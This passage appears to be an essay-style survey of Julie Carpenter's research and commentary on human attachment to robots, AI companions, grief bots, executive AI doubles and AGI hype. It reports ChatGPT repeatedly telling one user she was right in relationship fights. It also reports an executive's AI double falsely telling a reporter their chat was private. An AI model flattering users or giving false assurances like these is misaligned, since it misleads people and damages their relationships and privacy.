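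Her main example is a letter from a retired bomb technician who lost a robot in Iraq in 2006. He had named it Stacy 4 after his wife, who was also a bomb technician. When a blast destroyed it, he told his team leader, "My beautiful robot was killed". He recovered the pieces he could, cried, and felt as if he had lost a family member. He also wrote that robots were tools and that he would make the same decisions again.

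The letter is good evidence that a trained operator can grieve for a robot and still say he would risk it. It is weaker evidence about the role of loneliness, because the writer became attached to the robot even though he had someone to turn to. He was happily married, and he phoned his wife that night to tell her what had happened.

In the next essay in Campbell's book, Joanna Bryson and Ronny Bogani discuss robot nannies, which they call commercial products with commercial goals. They don't expect robots to do most children much psychological damage, but they worry that some children will develop a lifelong preference for a machine's predictable company. CCCB Lab's *Technogrief* goes further, arguing that companion devices are troubling because they work so well. The companion robot Moxie stopped working when its maker failed after a funding round fell through.

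The argument from solace has a serious problem, because Carpenter's best evidence comes from machines whose makers had nothing to gain from users' affection. Stacy 4's maker did not sell it to the Army by promising that a soldier would love it. A company that sells companionship does better the more its customers need the product, so the comfort it sells may be harmful even though the comfort soldiers got from robots in Iraq was not.

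### Is it cheating?

Carpenter's 2023 chapter on robots and infidelity in committed couples shifts the question from sex to feelings. Polls suggest that feelings are the right focus. IBTimes UK's *Is it cheating if you're having sex with a robot?* reported a YouGov survey of 1,146 people in which 36% of women and 29% of men called sex with a robot cheating, while 29% of women and 37% of men did not. Only 14% of respondents thought it counted as sexual intercourse, so some must have considered it cheating without considering it intercourse. Farrell cites a 2013 poll of 1,000 American adults in which 42% called it cheating. She credits the poll to Carpenter, but Carpenter's CV lists no such study, so Carpenter may only have quoted it.

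A person might be able to cheat on a partner with a robot even if the robot feels nothing. In Justice Everywhere's *Did I Cheat?*, a philosopher defines an emotional affair as a relationship that resembles the main one in the ways that define it, involves sustained thought about a life with someone else, and is hidden from the partner in ways that matter. Someone devoted to a chatbot could meet all three conditions, because they concern what the user feels and what the partner can see. A therapist quoted by AARP likewise says that what counts is whether the partner feels deceived, neglected or replaced, not whether the chatbot is conscious. If so, couples can decide what they owe each other without first settling what a robot is.

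### Habit or culture?

In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon offered the simpler explanation that people automatically apply social rules to computers. In one experiment they described, people rated a computer more favorably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as if to spare its feelings. Participants denied that they would ever do this. Nass and Moon concluded that a few cues, such as the use of words, trigger habits people learned from dealing with one another.

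Carpenter doesn't reject the idea that people respond to machines socially without thinking about it. She built her 2009 paper on Nass's earlier work with Byron Reeves, and in her essay on solace she calls the urge to treat some robots socially a desire "or instinct". Her experiment with the robot dog AIBO also fits this idea, since the players didn't notice how much they had favored it. But Nass and Moon were explaining why people are polite to a computer in the first few minutes, not why they would miss it months later.

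The two accounts differ on how people would respond to a machine that has been around for a long time but gives few social cues, such as a tracked robot that never speaks. Nass and Moon would expect little social response, while Carpenter would expect attachment to grow with use, and some of the technicians she studied did become attached. Their joking also looks deliberate, which is hard to reconcile with mindless habit. But McClelland cites research showing that even very young children attribute intentions to boxes and simple shapes that seem to move by themselves, so a moving robot may trigger an automatic response without a voice or a story.

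They also disagree about the effect of stories. If two groups met the same talking robot, one having heard that it was a companion and the other that it was a monitoring device, both should be about equally polite to it if social habits are automatic, but should treat it differently from the start if Carpenter is right. McClelland also cites a 2015 study by Mara and Appel as showing that science fiction stories can make humanlike robots seem less eerie. This is some evidence for Carpenter's view, but the study concerned unease, and people can still be polite to a machine that makes them uneasy.

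Carpenter told Fellows that younger technicians, who had grown up with video games, treated robots as social more readily than older ones did. This difference would be expected if culture shaped attachment, but not if attachment were purely automatic. But she also said that some of the older technicians had worked with larger, bulkier robots, so the difference may have come from the machines rather than the culture the technicians grew up with.

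## What does she say about AI companions, AI companies and AGI?

In her recent public comments, Carpenter criticizes companies more than users. She still treats attachment to a machine as an ordinary human response, but she objects to how chatbot makers profit from it. She gives her views in remarks to reporters and in essays on her blog, Drift, which she summarizes on her website. Both formats leave little room for evidence, so her claims need to be checked against other people's research.

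### Companions that keep people talking

An AI companion is a chatbot or robot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. In November 2025 the New York Post asked Carpenter about the "sexy" chatbots, including Ani, that Elon Musk's company xAI had added to its product Grok. Carpenter said that companies build such systems for "engagement and retention", not intimacy, and that the chatbots mirror emotion and imitate human vulnerability because that keeps people talking. She made a similar point to Star magazine that month about parasocial relationships, the one-sided bonds that fans form with celebrities. She said people have long formed such bonds, but chatbots deepen them by design because their familiar social cues make it easy to respond as if the relationship were mutual.

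A product harms its users if the techniques that hold their attention leave them worse off. A company's wish to keep its customers doesn't show that its product harms them, since novelists also want people to keep reading.

Dazed's *You, me and ChatGPT*, a July 2025 article that quotes Carpenter, describes a case where they may have. Lauren, 32, used ChatGPT "as a therapist" after fights with her boyfriend. It kept telling her she was right and offering to draft a breakup letter. When she looked through his phone, she found that he had been asking it for advice too, and that it had called her "a distraction". The article also includes people who said ChatGPT helped them. Berta, 30, said that ChatGPT, along with her friends, had helped her see her way out of a bad relationship, and Quadir Moore, 23, said it helped him work out his needs.

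Carpenter said in the article that people may doubt a friend who says they did the right thing, but when AI says it they "attribute way more intelligence to that than they should". Lauren's case suggests a further problem that a more intelligent model wouldn't remove, because ChatGPT had only her account of the fights in one conversation and only his in the other.

Dazed also cites an MIT study in which higher daily use of ChatGPT was correlated with more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and with less socializing. This is consistent with Carpenter's view of engagement, but the correlation could also arise because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

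### Users who know it isn't real

Carpenter often points out that a chatbot is not sentient and can't return anyone's affection. Most of the users that researchers have interviewed would agree. Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, interviewed users for *All the Lonely People*. Participants often began by saying they knew the chatbot wasn't real and didn't think or feel, then described relief, comfort and the freedom to say things they couldn't say elsewhere. Participants in *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) also described deep attachment to chatbots while denying them "real" human qualities such as sentience and rights.

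The technicians in Carpenter's first study talked this way about their robots, so the interviews support her general account of attachment. They don't contradict her claim about reciprocity, because they concern what users believe and feel, and no one interviewed argues that the chatbot loves its user back. But they weaken the idea that the comfort depends on a mistake, because most of these users already know they are talking to a machine and wouldn't learn anything from a label reminding them of it.

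The interviews are less useful for judging harm. People who still use a chatbot for comfort are likely to speak well of it, and researchers who recruit current users will miss those who quit after a bad experience. Relief during a conversation is also weak evidence of how someone will be doing a year later.

Carpenter's firmest advice is not to use chatbots as a substitute for therapy. She argues on her website that the systems can't offer genuine care and may reinforce harmful behavior. What people tell an AI "therapist" also falls outside HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, and companies can use it to train future models. She acknowledges that many Americans can't get mental healthcare, but thinks unregulated tools risk making matters worse.

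That advice is hard to follow for some of the people Data & Society interviewed, who would rather have seen a professional or confided in a friend but didn't feel they could. For them, the alternative to a chatbot may be no support at all. Carpenter's reasons mostly concern whether a chatbot is as good as a therapist, not whether it is better than nothing. Her point about privacy applies in both cases, and may apply most strongly to the people who get the most comfort from chatbots, because they have probably disclosed the most.

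In her essay "The Afterlife of a Prompt", Carpenter argues that private messages become material for the system that received them and lose their emotional context. "The Comfort of Scale" criticizes the marketing of chatbots as an "emotional detox" for treating distress as something to unload onto a machine, when it often comes from a person's surroundings and from what others expect of them. Someone whose job makes them miserable can complain to a chatbot every night and still have the same job, though the same is true of complaining to a friend.

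### What became of ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic content for verified adults. Carpenter commented on the decision in WIRED that month. She did not object to people expressing their sexuality creatively, but she worried that intimate conversation would get users accustomed to handing intimate data to large AI companies, which collect and reuse it in ways few people understand. Her press list includes a second WIRED article, from March 19, 2026, with the phrase "a new era of intimate surveillance" in its headline.

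A week later OpenAI shelved the plan. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), the company had already delayed the feature twice. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that some employees doubted that the product fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and that investors thought it might damage the company's reputation for too little commercial gain. OpenAI was also dropping what executives saw as side projects. The company said it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachments before deciding. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

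The episode partly supports Carpenter, because OpenAI announced the product and only later said that it needed to study attachment, the subject she has been raising since 2013. But it also counts against the view that a company will sell whatever keeps people talking, because investors, who might have been expected to want more engagement, were among those who objected.

It also exposes a conflict between protecting minors and protecting users' privacy. OpenAI introduced a system that estimates whether users are over 18 from how they interact with ChatGPT. In her essay "The Work of Being Read", Carpenter criticizes the belief that software can infer people's emotions and intentions from the data they leave behind. Estimating age is a more modest task, and it has a right answer, but it still requires the company to analyze the behavior of every user, including adults. Asking for identity documents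 instead would create its own privacy problem.

### Simulations of the dead

"Grief AI" is software that imitates a dead person, usually using messages, recordings or other traces they left. Carpenter's essay on it, "Your Settings Are Saved", refers in its subtitle to "the right to remain dead". She asks who gets to shape such a simulation and what happens when the living treat it as the dead person's authoritative voice.

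Consent given in advance would solve only part of this. A woman might agree before her death to let her children have a chatbot made from her letters, but she can't know what it will tell them ten years later about a marriage or a quarrel over the house. She can't agree to those particular statements or correct them. A simulation that only played back her own recordings would avoid the problem but be much less like talking to her.

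Later, in an interview with the counselor Charles Hill Jr. for Equilibria, Carpenter also raised the privacy of mourners, who may tell the simulation things they would tell nobody else. She said that continued contact with it can shape how a person grieves. Her view that attachment grows with use gives some reason to expect this, since a mourner may return to the simulation every day, but it doesn't indicate whether the effect would be good or bad. Some people might find it harder to accept the death, while a few conversations might help others say goodbye.

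### Executives' doubles

Some executives have made AI versions of themselves to attend meetings, answer employees' questions or speak to investors. Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025) names LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Zoom chief executive Eric Yuan among them. The executives say the doubles give more people access to them.

Carpenter told Axios that executives' AI doubles could suggest "a lack of accountability at the very top". On her website, she imagines an executive responding to a double's embarrassing remark by saying, "That wasn't me, that was the AI."

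The Axios reporter encountered a small example of this. Dara Ladjevardian, who heads the cloning company Delphi, links to his own double in his email signature. The reporter asked the double whether Ladjevardian could see their chat, and it said the conversation was private. Ladjevardian said that he could read the chats and that the wrong answer was probably a "bug". He may well be right, but the double had still given the reporter a false assurance about privacy in his name, and no one was held accountable.

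A company could deal with this by treating what the double says as the executive's own statement. Many executives would then use their doubles less, or allow them to say only harmless things. This rule wouldn't address Carpenter's other complaint, about status. Workers fear that AI will replace them, she said, while chief executives think their wisdom so special that they "need multiples of themselves". She also thinks that the work of dealing with people and interpreting what they mean holds an institution together, and that a leader who appears everywhere through a double instead of showing up removes some of that work.

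### Losing the choice to opt out

Carpenter also writes about the more ordinary AI tools that most people use. "Companion Species, Revisited" describes writing assistants and photo-sorting software as things people live alongside, which affect their habits without inspiring much affection. Her essay "When the Opt-Out Disappears" argues that schools and workplaces have begun to assume that people use such tools. Once an employer's deadlines and documentation standards are based on the use of AI, the essay argues, refusing it puts workers at a disadvantage even if no one has ordered them to use it, and consent loses much of its meaning.

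The workers in *Not everyone wants to use AI* (Bekele, 2025) fit this description. Noella Williams, a social media coordinator who objected to AI on environmental grounds, had to produce about 15 posts a day. Her employer encouraged her to use ChatGPT but didn't require it, and she said she could keep up only by using it. Shopify was more explicit. In a memo, its chief executive made AI use part of performance reviews and told teams to show why AI couldn't do a job before they asked for more resources.

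In the same article, Carpenter used the phrase "consent collapse" to describe AI features that companies build into products people already have, as Microsoft did when it added its Copilot assistant to Word and Excel. There is better evidence for this criticism. Bekele cites a 2025 study in which the design scholars Nolwenn Maudet, Anaëlle Beignon and Thomas Thibault examined how companies including Google, Adobe and Snapchat introduced AI features. They found that the companies gave these features the most valuable space on the screen and made them easy to trigger but difficult to turn off. Carpenter had warned designers about this kind of manipulation in her 2018 talk on dark patterns.

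Her argument about work needs more support. Employers have always chosen the tools, and few accountants can refuse to use a spreadsheet. On Carpenter's account, AI would be different because once managers have organized everything around its output, they find it harder to recognize and reward the work it can't do. A nurse who spends twenty minutes calming a patient may have nothing to enter in the system. In a more recent post, Carpenter makes a related criticism of Alpha School, where monitoring software counts measurable signs of attention as evidence of learning. Former students say they had to perform those signs.

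Carpenter also told Bekele that companies would probably keep investing in AI for a long time because they had already committed money to it and praised it in public. Bekele cites a 2025 MIT Media Lab report, according to which 95% of organizations had seen no return on investment. If that is right, pride and sunk costs could explain why they kept investing. But companies also invest in the hope of later returns, and a 2025 figure is weak evidence of what the much stronger systems of late 2026 are worth to them.

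### AGI as a salvation myth

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. In her essay "Why AGI Won't Save The World (And Who Wants You To Think It Will)", which seems to date from the first half of 2025, Carpenter argues that the promise of AGI has become "a kind of secular salvation myth", which its promoters present as inevitable. She says the essay isn't about whether AGI is technically possible. In her view, the promoters gain money from this promise, as well as the power to define what counts as intelligence, useful labor and human worth. She also argues that it draws attention away from harms AI is already doing, such as the exploitation of workers, environmental damage and the spread of surveillance.

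She later made a similar argument about how people talk about robots. In "The Misdirection", she discusses "clanker", an insult for robots that Star Wars popularized and people now use for real AI systems. She thinks it expresses anger at the companies behind the machines. In both essays she wants readers to look past the technology to the people who own it.

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* also describes AGI as a myth, and extends the criticism to people who warn about it. The institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, argues that enthusiasts and those who fear human extinction both support the picture of AI as supremely powerful. Its example is OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement, in which the company made its future product sound powerful by saying it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit society, or how much it could damage it.

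But the motives of AGI's promoters don't settle whether they are right. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works, but testing the drug is how we find out whether it does. Some of the people who warn about AGI also have no product to sell and would prefer that nobody build it. Promoters' interest in a claim is a good reason to check it carefully, but Carpenter sets feasibility aside in her essay and leaves that checking to others.

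Her title makes a stronger claim than this approach can support. One could defend the claim without judging feasibility by arguing that even a very capable AGI would mainly benefit its owners. That could be true of wages and political power. It is harder to argue about, say, a cure for a common cancer, which could help many people even if it made one company very rich. Weighing these possibilities requires asking what AGI could do, and how soon.

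Carpenter's own theory that stories guide what engineers build also makes the question difficult to leave out. If she is right, a story about AGI that attracts enormous sums and many talented engineers makes AGI more likely, even if the story is self-serving.

Her claim about distraction is separate and could be true even if AGI is close. It assumes that attention to future AI takes attention away from present harms. That may happen in a legislature with time for only one AI bill. But the two can also go together, since someone who worries about what AI companies may build next year has a reason to ask how they treat their workers and users now.

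### Alignment, catastrophic risk and policy

On her website and in her comments to Dazed and Axios, Carpenter doesn't state a position on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or say how likely she thinks AI is to cause a catastrophe. Readers can't infer her views on these risks from the AGI essay, because someone who thinks companies oversell AGI as salvation may or may not also think it dangerous. In March 2023 she spoke to Bloomberg about what she calls the "big ethical claims" made for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, but her site doesn't record what she thought of them.

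She is more definite that AI companies should answer for the harm their chatbots do now. She told Dazed that companies "can't have it both ways" by presenting a product as wise and authoritative without being accountable when it misinforms people. She didn't say whether she wanted courts, regulators or the companies themselves to enforce this.

In February 2025 she appeared on the Policy Horizons Canada panel about AI and love with Marisa Tschopp, another specialist, and members of the Prime Minister's Youth Council. The event helped launch a report on the future of AI. Policy Horizons Canada (2025) raised the possibility, among others, that people who rely on AI for company might become worse at listening and empathy, that fewer people might marry, and that loneliness might increase. These were possibilities for officials to prepare for, not forecasts.

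In her account of the panel, Carpenter asks how governments should regulate relationships with AI to make them ethical and safe, but she doesn't propose a law or a standard. Some of her complaints suggest one. For instance, if the trouble with AI therapy is that HIPAA doesn't cover it, Congress could extend medical privacy rules to chatbots that companies market for mental health. That would protect people who choose a product sold as therapy, but not Lauren, who was using ordinary ChatGPT.
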